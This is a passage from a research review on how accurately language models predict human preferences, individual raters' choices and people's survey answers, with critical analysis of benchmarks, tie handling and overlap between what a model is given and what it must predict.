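|---|---|---|
| Chat answers in MT-Bench | 73.6% without training on the votes | about 81% |
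| Chat answers in the Arena, general judges | 65.4% to 69.7%, depending on the dataset | unknown (one vote per pair) |
| Chat answers in the Arena, its own reward model | 71.5% to 87.5%, depending on the type of request | unknown (one vote per pair) |
| Websites | about 70% | unknown (one vote per pair) |
| Data analyses | 67.2% | unknown (one vote per pair) |
| Written arguments | 72.0%, against the majority | 56.0% |

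The 81% agreement from MT-Bench shouldn't be used to fill the gaps, because agreement depends on the pairs of answers as well as the people judging them. Cao and colleagues had seven people judge 23 pairs of chatbot answers, including 21 chosen because models disagreed about them. Two raters agreed 57.6% of the time on those 21 pairs and always on the other two. Arena votes also come from the person who wrote the request, who may know more about what they wanted than a second rater would.

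### What leaving out ties does

Many voting systems let people call two answers equally good, and researchers usually drop these ties before calculating accuracy. Ties made up 22.5% to 28.6% of the pairs in the three *JudgeProfile* datasets that recorded them.

Dropping ties raises agreement substantially. In *BrowserArena* (2025), people watched two AI agents do the same web task and judged which did better. On 25 tasks, two people agreed 57.6% of the time with ties included and 83% without them. The majority vote among new raters matched the original user's verdict on 63.2% of tasks with ties included and on all of them with tie votes removed. In *MindTailor*, dropping ties similarly raised agreement between pairs of model judges from 66–76% to 82–91%.

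*BrowserArena* concludes that people differ more in how readily they call a tie than in which agent they think did better. That is plausible, but dropping ties also removes the closest pairs, on which people would probably disagree most if they had to choose.

Suppose two people judge 100 pairs of answers. Both name a winner on 60 pairs, and they name the same one on 49 of those. Both call a tie on 14. On the other 26, one names a winner and the other calls a tie. With ties included, they agree on 63 of 100 pairs. Excluding every pair that either person called a tie raises agreement to 49 of 60, or 82%, because the 26 mixed verdicts no longer count as disagreements.

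This way of counting also gives people an advantage over models. A pair counts toward human agreement only if both people named a winner, but a judge has to predict the winner of every pair on which one person named one. In the example, the first person names a winner on 73 pairs. If the second person had to guess on the 13 of these they had called ties, they would match about 55.5 of the 73, or 76%. A judge that scored 76% would do as well as a person, even though the published human figure would be 82%.

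Filtering out near-ties and careless votes also makes people look more predictable than they are in ordinary use. Chi and colleagues kept only pairs of websites whose code differed by at least 5% and whose users had spent at least a minute trying them. Cao and colleagues screened their collection using one judge's verdicts that stayed the same in both answer orders, which probably removed some close calls. Such filters make sense if the aim is to learn which answer is better, because a careless vote between two nearly identical answers is weak evidence of that. But a judge that is right on 67% of decisive pairs and never predicts a tie would be right on only about 50% of all pairs if a quarter of them were ties.

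### Where judges and users disagree

The judges' errors in DSArena were systematic, so they didn't cancel out over many comparisons. When two reports had different numbers of figures, users chose the one with more 69.7% of the time, while the three judges chose it 56.7% of the time on average. Users also chose the report with more pages more often than the judges did, 68.9% to 57.6%. The judges favored the analysis with more tool calls (steps such as running code) more often than users did, 67.9% to 60.6%, and also more often favored the one that had produced more files.

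Users and the judges chose the report with more words or tables about equally often, so users were not simply voting for length. In their written explanations, the judges emphasized validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions. In one comparison about survival analysis, a user preferred the report with the stronger charts. All three judges chose the other report, and two gave as reasons that it properly handled incomplete follow-up data and didn't treat a non-significant result as proof that two groups were the same.

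The difference was largest in 37 comparisons where the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of them (40.5%), while the judges chose it in 25 to 29 (67.6% to 78.4%). These percentages favor the judges, since they also decided which report was more correct. Some users may have disagreed with their assessment, and others may never have checked which report was more correct.

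The disagreements also changed the models' rankings. Sun and colleagues ranked the 12 models from the same 500 comparisons, and the correlation between each judge's ranking and the users' ranking was between 0.455 and 0.643.

Adding more model judges doesn't correct their errors, because different judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, any two of eight untrained judges agreed on about 73% of items when the ads were labeled. A majority vote of all eight was still less accurate than a single 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences.

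The judges in *JudgeProfile* also tend to make the same errors. They matched the reference labels 66.5% of the time on average, so two judges with independent errors would agree on roughly 55% of pairs, but the actual agreement was 74.0%. Part of this overlap comes from the raters' votes, because when a rater picks the less popular answer, every judge that predicts the popular one is wrong.

Cao and colleagues also looked at why judges disagree. They had each judge compare the answers on 87 qualities, such as detail, warmth and correctness. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. This counts only comparisons where each judge's verdict stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped; when each judge compared the answers only once, the figure was 69.5%. The seven human raters compared a few qualities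 per pair and showed a similar pattern, agreeing on 92.3% of those comparisons but only 62.1% of the overall winners.

If model judges detect similar differences between answers to those people do but weigh them differently, changing the weights should bring their choices closer to people's. The researchers kept each judge's comparisons fixed and fitted new weights to part of each dataset. Average accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 63.5% to 68.5% across the 11 datasets of human or AI preferences, but only from 60.4% to 63.8% on general Arena votes.

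A single set of weights for all users can capture only what they have in common. Two people may agree about which answer is shorter but vote for different answers because one wants a short answer and the other wants a detailed one.

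## How well can a model predict one particular rater?

With a few dozen of a person's past ratings, a model can predict that person's next rating clearly better than it can from the rated text alone. Without past ratings, knowing the person's age, gender, race and education barely improves the prediction. But in the most direct tests on people's own choices between chatbot answers, tailoring predictions to each person has improved them little or not at all.

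### Ways to fit a model to one rater

One approach learns a vector, a list of numbers, for each rater. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, describe a 2025 method of this kind called LoRe. It gives each answer several component scores and combines them with weights that belong to the rater:

r(x, y) = w₁ × r₁(x, y) + w₂ × r₂(x, y) + …

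The component scores are the same for everyone, but the weights differ between raters. Suppose r₁ rewards brevity and r₂ rewards detail. A short answer scores 2 on r₁ and 0 on r₂, and a long one scores 0 on r₁ and 2 on r₂. If Ana's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, her total is 1.8 for the short answer and 0.2 for the long one, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 83% chance that she picks the short one. If Ben's weights are 0.1 and 0.9, the chance that he picks the short one is 17%.

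The weights have to come from the person's past choices, so the method can't be personalized to someone who hasn't made any. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a chatbot with a similar vector for each user and used one generic vector for everybody else.

A persona made of demographic facts needs no past choices, but the model has to work out how people like that tend to judge.

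Past choices can also go in the prompt, with no further training. A simple baseline in *EXACT* (2026) puts the user's earlier requests and choices before each new request. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) first turns this history into a written persona.

Finally, a reward model can include a user variable that it infers from a person's choices, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026). *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's scoring rule from a few examples. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) instead adjusts the reward model itself to each new user from a few choices. All of these methods need some choices from a new rater, and usually few are available. PRISM, the dataset of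 scored chatbot answers, contains only about 19.5 comparisons per person, according to *EXACT*.

### Known raters and new raters

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a rater's demographics and identity improve predictions made from the text alone. It combined five datasets in which US raters judged the intimacy of tweets, the sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the safety of conversations with AI. Together the datasets contain 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 people.

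The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to predict each person's rating. One version received only the text. The others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both. The team scored each version with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most cases of a given rating and is usually right when it predicts that rating. They calculated F1 for each possible rating and averaged the results, so rare ratings counted as much as common ones.

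In one test, the model predicted how people would rate new texts after training on other ratings by the same people, about 29 to 35 per person in four of the datasets and 244 per person in the safety data. Giving the model demographic facts about the rater improved its predictions a little on all five tasks. Giving it the rater's ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID didn't improve them substantially further.

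The other test used new raters, whose ratings the model had not trained on. It could still have trained on other people's ratings of the same texts. Adding the raters' demographics or ID numbers to the text improved predictions negligibly at most. The ID numbers could not have helped, since an unfamiliar number carries no information. The result for demographics is more informative, because a model that had learned how, say, women in their sixties judge politeness should have been better at predicting the ratings of new women in that group.

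Demographics helped with known raters largely because some profiles fit only one person, so the model could associate the profile with that person's habits, as it could with an ID number. Orlikowski and colleagues compared people who shared a profile with people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test set, and the large gains were for the unique profiles. The intimacy data, for example, include only one Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high school education or less.

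Another possible explanation the researchers raise is that people with rare profiles have had experiences that shape their judgments more strongly. The new-rater test can't rule this out, because a model has no examples to learn from when nobody in training shared a rater's profile.

### Studies that report gains from demographics

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*. They used two datasets in which people judged whether online posts were hateful or toxic, and gave their model seven or eight facts about each rater, including political ideology and sexuality. The model scored an F1 of 0.725 on hate speech and 0.645 on toxicity, compared with 0.415 and 0.486 for a model that received only the text.

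But Zhang and Çöltekin split the data by text, so most of the test raters also appeared in training. Their counts imply that this was true of 2,262 of the 2,263 raters in the hate speech test and about two-thirds of those in the toxicity test. With seven or eight facts per person instead of four, more of the profiles are likely to be unique, so they could identify individual raters even more easily.

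The text-only model was also a very weak baseline. It was trained on each post's majority label but tested on individual labels. When it labeled a post hateful, the rater agreed 43.8% of the time. Raters labeled 42.6% of the test items hateful, so flagging posts at random would have been almost as precise. Flagging every post would score an F1 of about 0.60 on hate speech and 0.62 on toxicity, where the best model scored only 0.645.

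*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that sends each item to specialized subnetworks according to the rater's demographics. It had the lowest average error of the models tested for every demographic group in a large toxicity dataset, and for all but one kind of group in two others. But the model also learns a vector for each rater, and in four of the five datasets, 85% to 92% of raters appeared in both the training and test data.

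The overlap in the toxicity data was only 40%, but the reported errors average over known and new raters, so they don't show whether demographics helped with the new ones. Neither study contradicts *Beyond Demographics*, where demographics also helped with known raters.

### People's own choices between chatbot answers

Knowing who the rater is may help a model less with predicting choices than with predicting ratings. Someone who finds everything slightly more offensive than other people do will give almost every text a higher rating, and a model can learn this from a few dozen examples. In a choice between two answers, the same tendency shifts both scores equally, so it doesn't affect which one the person picks. The model then has to learn the person-by-item signal, the stable part of a person's answer to a particular item that their general tendency doesn't explain, which is probably harder.

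Eldagla and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on two datasets of real choices. They split each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

w = shared weights + personal deviation

Setting each person's deviation from the shared weights to zero shows how much the personal part of the model contributes. The test used 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries, with a median of 225 choices per person. A standard reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. Fitting the shared weights raised this to about 67%, and removing the personal deviations changed it by less than 0.1 percentage points. The deviations did not improve predictions even for people with at least 250 choices.

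The team also predicted each person's choices with weights fitted to another person chosen at random. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, these weights worked about as well as the person's own. On PRISM, the shared weights alone raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%.

A method that can't detect personal preferences would produce the same result, so the researchers tried it on artificial users with opposing tastes. Weights fitted to each user predicted 91.1% of choices, while one set shared by everyone predicted 52.2%. The researchers also added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. PRISM therefore has enough choices per person for the method to find a strong, simple preference.

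The method could still miss subtler preferences. Even with artificial users, it matched only about half to their own tastes. It also relied on one 8-billion-parameter reward model to represent the answers, which may leave out features on which people differ.

Personalization did not help with new users either. Eldagla and colleagues kept the shared weights fixed and fitted a personal deviation for each of 60 new people, using 5, 10, 25 or 50 of that person's choices. With five choices, predictions were 1.2 points less accurate than with the shared weights alone, because the fit mostly picked up noise. With more choices, accuracy matched that of the shared weights but never exceeded it. The shared weights worked as well for these people as for the people in the training data.

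Some published gains from personal weights are wrong. The software released with LoRe stored each chosen answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks around it, so a model could identify the chosen answer by its formatting. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it started from. LoRe's developers confirmed in correspondence that the error had affected their published figures.

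Other tests are too small or too selective to give a general figure. *EXACT* samples ten PRISM users with about 20 comparisons each. With at most 200 choices, the measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the test could miss a modest gain or show one by chance. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* uses choices by 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM users, but keeps only pairs on which five model judges strongly disagreed. Personal taste can affect choices between these pairs more than it can for ordinary pairs.

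The right baseline on these sets is a model that has learned what people generally like. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned reward model with 8 billion parameters reaches 67.2% accuracy on the Arena choices and 63.3% on the PRISM choices.

### PRISM participants two years later

Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back about two years after the original study. Each person wrote a request and saw answers from four chatbots, without knowing which was which. All were based on Meta's Llama models, and Kirk and colleagues had adapted three of them using the PRISM data:

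| Chatbot | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with a vector for each person | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's preferences together | 28.5% |
| Not adapted | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the person in its prompt | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training on everyone's preferences. The personal vectors added 3.3 points, a gain that was borderline statistically significant. After full conversations, people didn't rank either fine-tuned chatbot first significantly more often than the other, though they rated the personal version 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. Changing tastes are unlikely to be the main reason the gain was small, since 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 description of their ideal AI still fitted.

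This experiment tested whether a chatbot could produce answers that a person likes, which is a different skill from predicting their choice. To test prediction directly, the researchers asked GPT-4o to play each participant and rank the chatbots as that person would. It received the person's demographics, their description of their values and how they wanted AI to behave, and transcripts of their four conversations.

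GPT-4o picked the person's favorite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Always naming the chatbot with personal vectors would be right about a third of the time, judging by the odds Kirk and colleagues report. Participants' own ratings and rankings, given in the same session, agreed on the favorite 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o therefore closed only about a fifth of the gap between the simple rule's accuracy and people's consistency with themselves. Every simulated participant had a profile, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of that small gain came from the profile.

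The same simulation closely reproduced the average preferences. Estimates of the four chatbots' overall popularity based on GPT-4o's rankings correlated 0.99 with those based on human rankings, although GPT-4o reversed the order of the two fine-tuned chatbots.

### Higher scores on other tests

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a test from 2,830 questions, each asked by a different user. Every question comes with a rubric, a list of things the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and one that deliberately avoided it. The test counts the first as the user's preference, although the users never compared the two answers.

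Gemini 3 Flash achieved the highest score, 75.9%, on questions about lifestyle and personal development. It averaged about 74.8% over all the questions, though it may have had an advantage because it had written the answers. Reward models that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned with personalization methods scored between 48.8% and 67.6%. These models had trained on Arena votes, so the change of task may partly explain their lower scores.

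In this main test, the models received no profile of the user, so a score of 75.9% shows how often the answer that fits the user's rubric is also the one a model prefers by default. The two often match because most people would want many of the rubric's requirements, such as practical advice or a clear structure. Human checkers also gave the rejected answers lower marks for general helpfulness, 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the intended answers. A simple classifier that used only the frequency of function words, such as "the" and "of", identified the intended answer up to 65% of the time.

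Profiles made of the user's past questions gave mixed results. They lowered the accuracy of ordinary reward models. They helped fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters in 12 of 15 comparisons, but helped those with 3 billion in only 5 of 15. The best fine-tuned score, 71.2%, came from a small model without the profile summary, although the paper's appendix suggests it still received other information about the user.

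When the prompt included the rubric, Gemini 3 Flash chose the intended answer at least 97.8% of the time. Applying a preference is easy once it is written down, but inferring it from someone's history is difficult.

*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher accuracy, 93.8% on news articles and 94.6% on a mixture of emails, essays and other writing. But its task is to recognize a writing style. Given a text by one author, the model has to pick which of two others is closer in style. The closer one is usually by the same author or is a version of their text with a few synonyms swapped in. The other is by someone else or from a language model. The test used only five authors, all new to the model, and none of them chose between answers.

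Style matching can be useful for a program that drafts emails in someone's voice, but it is weak evidence about preferences, because people don't necessarily want a chatbot to write as they do. Llama 3.1 70B scored 94.3% on both sets without special training, so the result is also weak evidence of what the personalized training adds beyond a larger general model.

Human ratings of personalized answers don't solve the problem if they come from people other than the user. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, took facts about real users from their chatbot conversations and had five models write answers with and without those facts. Three hired annotators then rated how much they preferred one version to the other. The predictions of small reward models trained on such ratings had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings.

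The annotators' ratings correlated 0.325 with each other, so a correlation of 0.3 is close to what a second annotator would achieve. If the target was the annotators' average, the models did somewhat worse than an annotator would, since one annotator would correlate about 0.40 with the average of the other two. The annotators were judging on behalf of strangers, so the users themselves might have agreed with the models more or less often than the annotators did.

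## How well can a model predict one person's survey answers?

A model can predict much of what someone will say in a survey if it is given what they have said about related topics. When the questions are new, hundreds of earlier answers may help little more than a few demographic facts. This is a large part of why some simulations come fairly close to the consistency with which people repeat their own answers, while others barely beat a model with no information about the person.

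### Two hours of interview

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 participants from an online panel in the summer of 2024, using quotas to make the group resemble the US adult population. An AI interviewer took each person through a shortened script from the American Voices Project, a large interview study of Americans' lives. The script's 99 questions start with the person's life story and go on to family, work, health, money, politics and race. The interviewer added about 82 follow-up questions on average, and each participant's replies came to about 6,500 words. Researchers outside the team had written the script, so it wasn't designed to draw out the answers the simulations would later have to predict.

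The revised version of the study, from November 2026, uses Claude Opus 5.5 to answer 150 General Social Survey questions and a 44-question personality test in each participant's place. The team varied what the model knew about the person:

| Information about the person | Survey answers predicted exactly | Correlation with the person's five trait scores | Average error in trait scores (1-to-5 scale) |
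|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race, party and ideology | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| A paragraph they wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Their other survey and personality answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Their interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Their interview and their other answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| The person's own retest after two weeks | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The demographic facts were almost useless for the survey questions, since giving everyone the most common answer scores 59.3%. The paragraphs participants wrote about themselves did no better. Participants described themselves as they might to a stranger, and such a description can be accurate without covering the opinions a survey measures. One participant wrote about being 20, living in New York, and liking sports, travel and restaurants, which gives little indication of their views on gun permits or banks.

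Interviews and survey answers each closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeated their own answers on a retest. Together, they closed two-thirds of it.

Exact-match accuracy also depends on the answer format. With both sources, the model got 83.8% of yes/no questions right but only 63.3% of questions with ordered answers, such as "always wrong" to "not wrong at all". When asked again, people also repeated fewer of their own answers to ordered questions (72.3%) than to yes/no questions (88.4%). A survey with more yes/no questions would therefore make the same simulations look more accurate.

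Much of the benefit came from a small part of the interview. When the team randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%, so the model relied mostly on what people said rather than how they said it.

### How much the interviews gave away

Peng and colleagues objected that the accuracy reported in the first version of the interview study was hard to judge without knowing how far the interviews overlapped with the survey. The revised version addresses this partly by dropping 27 near-duplicate questions. Keeping them would have raised the accuracy of the interview simulations from 69.4% to 72.4%.

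The second was to measure the remaining overlap. For 200 participants, Claude Opus 5.5 read the full transcript and judged whether it stated or implied the person's answer to each of the 150 questions. It judged 10.5% of the answers to be stated and a further 31% to be implied. For example, someone who says they vote in nearly every election probably voted in 2016, and someone who has been on disability benefits for 17 years probably has no supervisor at work. Other inferences were looser, such as predicting a participant's view of the death penalty from her description of herself as very liberal.

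Interview transcripts stated or implied the answers most often for questions about facts and self-descriptions (about 70%), and much less often for questions about political, social and moral attitudes (about a quarter). Using interviews instead of survey answers improved predictions most on the questions whose answers participants had most often stated in the interviews.

On questions whose answers the interview neither stated nor implied, the interview simulations still beat the demographic ones by 5 points, so overlap isn't the whole explanation. But the same model made the predictions and judged the overlap. It may have missed clues when judging overlap that it used when predicting, so some of those 5 points could come from overlap too.

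The survey-based simulations used information even closer to the answers being predicted. The team removed only the questions the model had to answer and kept the person's answers to related ones. For example, when the model predicted whether someone thinks sex before marriage is wrong, its input included their answer to the same question about people aged 14 to 16. By the same kind of labeling, a person's other answers stated or implied 54.8% of the answers to be predicted, more than the interviews did.

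Timing also made the task easier, because participants gave the interview, the survey answers in the prompt and the answers to be predicted in the same round of the study. When the team scored the predictions against participants' answers from two weeks later, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7% with interviews and survey answers combined, from 69.3% to 67.7% with survey answers alone, and from 69.4% to 68.5% with interviews alone. The accuracy of the demographic simulations fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

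This is likely because some of what looks like noise across two weeks is predictable within one round. A gloomy mood, or a tendency that day to avoid the ends of every scale, affects many answers at once. The 70.7% figure is also fairer to compare with people's 79.5% retest agreement, because both involve predicting answers two weeks ahead. If guessing the most common answer is as accurate in the second round as in the first, the best simulations close about 56% of the gap between that guess and retest agreement, rather than two-thirds.

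### What became of the 85% figure

The widely quoted ratio of 85%, which Toubia and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both repeat, came from GPT-4o and included the 27 overlapping questions. Without those questions, GPT-4o's ratio is 83%. Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 88% with interviews and 92% with both interviews and survey answers. Park and colleagues now report these ratios only in the supplement, in parentheses after the raw accuracies.

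Most of each ratio doesn't depend on the interview. Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 0.77 with only five demographic facts, and the interview adds about 0.11, for a ratio of 0.88. GPT-4o reaches 0.71 with demographics alone, and the interview adds 0.12.

### Two kinds of personality correlation

The personality correlations are high partly because the team calculated them across the five traits within each participant and then averaged them. If most people are more agreeable than neurotic, for example, a model can achieve a high correlation by predicting the typical profile for everyone.

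The demographic simulations seem to have roughly predicted the sample average for everyone. Their correlation of 0.73 looks high, but their average error of 0.65 is the same as the error from using that average.

A correlation across people is a harder test. On this measure, the interview simulations' correlation with people's trait scores falls from 0.83 to 0.56, while people's own retest correlation is 0.86. Zhang and Ma, in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM–Based Digital Twins* (2026), similarly found strong correlations within each participant's profile but weaker ones for individual items.

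On the survey questions, the simulations that had both interviews and survey answers were better at telling people apart. Their correlation across people was 0.64 on questions with ordered answers and 0.76 on yes/no questions, compared with 0.76 and 0.88 for the retest. These are latent correlations, which estimate how closely the underlying opinions match when the survey offers only a few answers. They are usually higher than ordinary correlations, so they can't be compared directly with the personality figures or with results from other studies, but the simulations still clearly captured real differences between people.

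### Five hundred answers and new questions

Toubia and colleagues built their digital twins from a different kind of information. Their 2,058 participants answered 500 questions over three rounds, taking about two hours on average. Each twin's persona contained one participant's answers to 412 of these questions: 14 on demographics, 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive ability and 34 on economic preferences such as patience and willingness to take risks.

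The twins predicted the other 88 answers, 48 from experiments on biased reasoning and 40 about whether to buy a product at a given price. A personality test gives few direct clues about those buying decisions.

Ahn and colleagues later found that the twins' accuracy of 71.7% was lower than the accuracy of simply predicting each item's mean. Toubia and colleagues tried 11 combinations of model, persona format and prompting method, and accuracy stayed between 67.9% and 71.9%. On some tasks, all the twins gave the same answer. For example, in one choice between two gambles, every twin took the safer option, while the human participants were split.

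Peng and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2026) then tested the twins more broadly. They invited the same participants to 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part in at least one. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Acting as each person's twin, GPT-4.1 answered the same questions, this time with the person's complete record from the original survey, about 128,000 characters long.

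The team compared these twins with versions that had only the 14 demographic facts or an empty persona, which was the same prompt for everyone with no personal information:

| Persona | Normalized accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 62.9 | 0.001 |
| Empty | 73.4 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 74.6 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 74.8 | 0.197 |

Giving the model more than 500 of a person's answers raised accuracy by only 1.4 points over an empty persona. The 0.2-point advantage over giving it demographics was not statistically significant (p = 0.37).

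The correlations show a clearer benefit from the full record. But at a correlation of 0.197, the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variance in people's answers (0.197² = 0.039). Noise alone is unlikely to explain the low correlation, because a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of about 0.78 if people answered these questions as consistently as they answered the Twin-2K-500 items that Ahn and colleagues analyzed.

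Not all of the 0.197 correlation comes from knowledge of the person, because the empty persona, which had no information about anyone, reached 0.080. In some of the studies, participants saw different versions of a question, and a model can predict which version will draw higher answers. This could raise the twins' correlation too.

To see whether a different setup would help, Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The highest correlation they found was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero. Condensing each person's record to about 13,000 characters, a tenth of its length, worked about as well as using the full record.

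### Why interviews seemed to help more

Park and colleagues found that interviews added 9 points to accuracy in predicting survey answers, while Peng and colleagues found that a full survey record added almost nothing beyond demographics. Newer models don't explain the difference, because GPT-4o gained 9.4 points from the interviews and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 9.0. Interviews also don't seem to be inherently better than surveys, since the two did equally well in Park and colleagues' comparison.

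Part of the difference arises because near misses already get most of the credit under normalized accuracy, which leaves it less room to rise than exact-match accuracy.

How closely the persona information relates to the questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues' data allow a comparison using the same people, model and interviews. The interview transcripts stated or implied about 53% of the answers to the personality questions, and the simulations based on them correlated with trait scores across people at 0.56, about two-thirds of the retest correlation. For choices in the economic games, the model found a basis for inference in only 5.5% of cases, and the correlation was 0.11, a quarter of the retest correlation of 0.44.

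Results for individual outcomes in the study by Peng and colleagues support the same conclusion. The full record helped a great deal in predicting answers to the question about feeling a lack of control, and it included questionnaires on anxiety and depression, which cover similar feelings. Correlations were also higher than average for outcomes related to personality, the subject of more than half the questions in the record.

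Correlations were lower than average on political outcomes, even though the personas stated each person's party and ideology. Knowing someone's party and ideology is apparently a poor substitute for knowing their views on the specific issue.

### Opinions on one topic

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a small study, directly tested how much it matters whether a model's information is about the right topic. It collected opinions on healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (rules about what can be built where). More than 120 people took part, and 54 passed the quality checks. Each filled in a questionnaire and discussed their reasoning with a chatbot in an interview of 8 to 20 questions and answers.

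The first task was to predict a person's current belief from the rest of their interview about surveillance cameras. For example, a model had to predict whether the person thinks more accurate technology would make them more or less supportive of the cameras. Because the target answers came from the same interview, the model had closely related information to work from. The best system scored 77.6%, compared with 65.8% for always giving the most common answer. Participants who retook the task after two weeks matched their own answers 84.8% of the time, so the system closed about 62% of the gap between that baseline and participants' own consistency.

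The second task was to predict how people would respond to a new situation. One question asked how the person's opinion would be affected if the cameras' footage were kept for only two days and checked only after a problem. Participants answered on a 10-point scale and rated the importance of several reasons on a 5-point scale. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two points on the 10-point scale or one point on the 5-point scale.

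Even with this tolerance, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 68.6%. Guessing the most common answer scored 58.2%, and people's own retest answers scored 85.7%, so the model closed about 38% of the gap between the two. Both retest figures come from only 13 people, and the true values could plausibly be about 5 points higher or lower.

The researchers then changed what GPT-4o knew about the person:

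| Information about the person | Current beliefs | Responses to new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| Their answers about a different topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| Their answers about the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |

The model needed an interview with the same person about the same topic to predict much better than it did from demographics. What the person had said about another topic was no more useful than demographics for predicting current beliefs, and only slightly more useful for new situations. Another person's interview about the same topic didn't help, and the model scored 39.3% with it on new situations.

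Demographics are a poor baseline here, though, because when given demographics, GPT-4o did worse than a rule that always gives the most common answer. With the person's own answers about the topic, GPT-4o beat that rule by 8.9 points for current beliefs and 4.9 for new situations. These gains are smaller than the 16 and 23 points over demographics in the table.

Longer interviews helped with only one of the tasks, if at all. Going from five questions and answers to the full interview raised accuracy on current beliefs by about 5 points, though with so few participants the gain could be due to chance. Accuracy on new situations never changed by more than a point.

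In new situations, the models had the most trouble predicting whether someone's opinion would change at all. On healthcare questions, GPT-4o was right about this only 49% of the time. It predicted the direction of a change with 89% accuracy. Li and colleagues found that models tend to assume people will keep their current view. The retest suggests that people's responses to these situations are fairly stable, so they should be predictable in principle. But someone can explain at length why they support surveillance cameras without mentioning what would change their mind.

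## How much of the accuracy comes from knowing the person?

Usually, little of the accuracy comes from knowing the person. In four public datasets, language models given information about a person predicted that person's answers less accurately than the average of other people's answers did. The models pick up real differences between people, but they miss most of the differences that are specific to a question. A German study found much larger gains from personal information, probably because its personas covered the same topics as its test questions.

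### The parts of an answer

An answer consists of the item mean, the person's stable signal and noise. Ahn and colleagues split the stable signal once more:

z = m + g + q + e

Here m is the item mean and e is noise. The general tendency, g, is how far above or below the item means a person's answers stably lie on average. The person-by-item signal, q, is whatever else is stable about their answer to this particular item. Suppose Ana answers three items in March and again in April:

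| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Ana's general tendency | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Her person-by-item signal | +20 | −15 | −5 |
| Noise in March | +10 | −10 | +15 |
| Answer in March | 95 | 20 | 65 |
| Noise in April | −10 | +10 | −15 |
| Answer in April | 75 | 40 | 35 |

Ana's two answers to each item average 85, 30 and 50, which differ from the item means by +25, −10 and 0. These deviations average +5, which is her general tendency. Subtracting it from each deviation leaves the person-by-item signal. Someone who knew only the item means and her general tendency would predict 65, 45 and 55, which is 20 points too low on the item she feels most strongly about.

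Noise doesn't cancel this neatly in real data, so Ahn and colleagues estimated how much each part varies across the whole sample instead of calculating it for each person. If people who give high answers on one item also tend to do so on the others, that counts as general tendency. A deviation that recurs in the second round but doesn't extend to other items counts as person-by-item signal.

For the 49 repeated items in Twin-2K-500, the general tendency accounts for 6.4% of the variance in people's deviations, the person-by-item signal for 54.8% and noise for 38.8%. The corresponding standard deviations are about 7, 19 and 16 points on the 0–100 scale.

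Most of the stable differences between people are therefore specific to the question, but they need not be unique to one person. A conservative might support some policies more than most people do and others less. These differences largely cancel out in the conservative's average across policies, so the effect of ideology shows up mainly in the person-by-item signal.

### Results in four datasets

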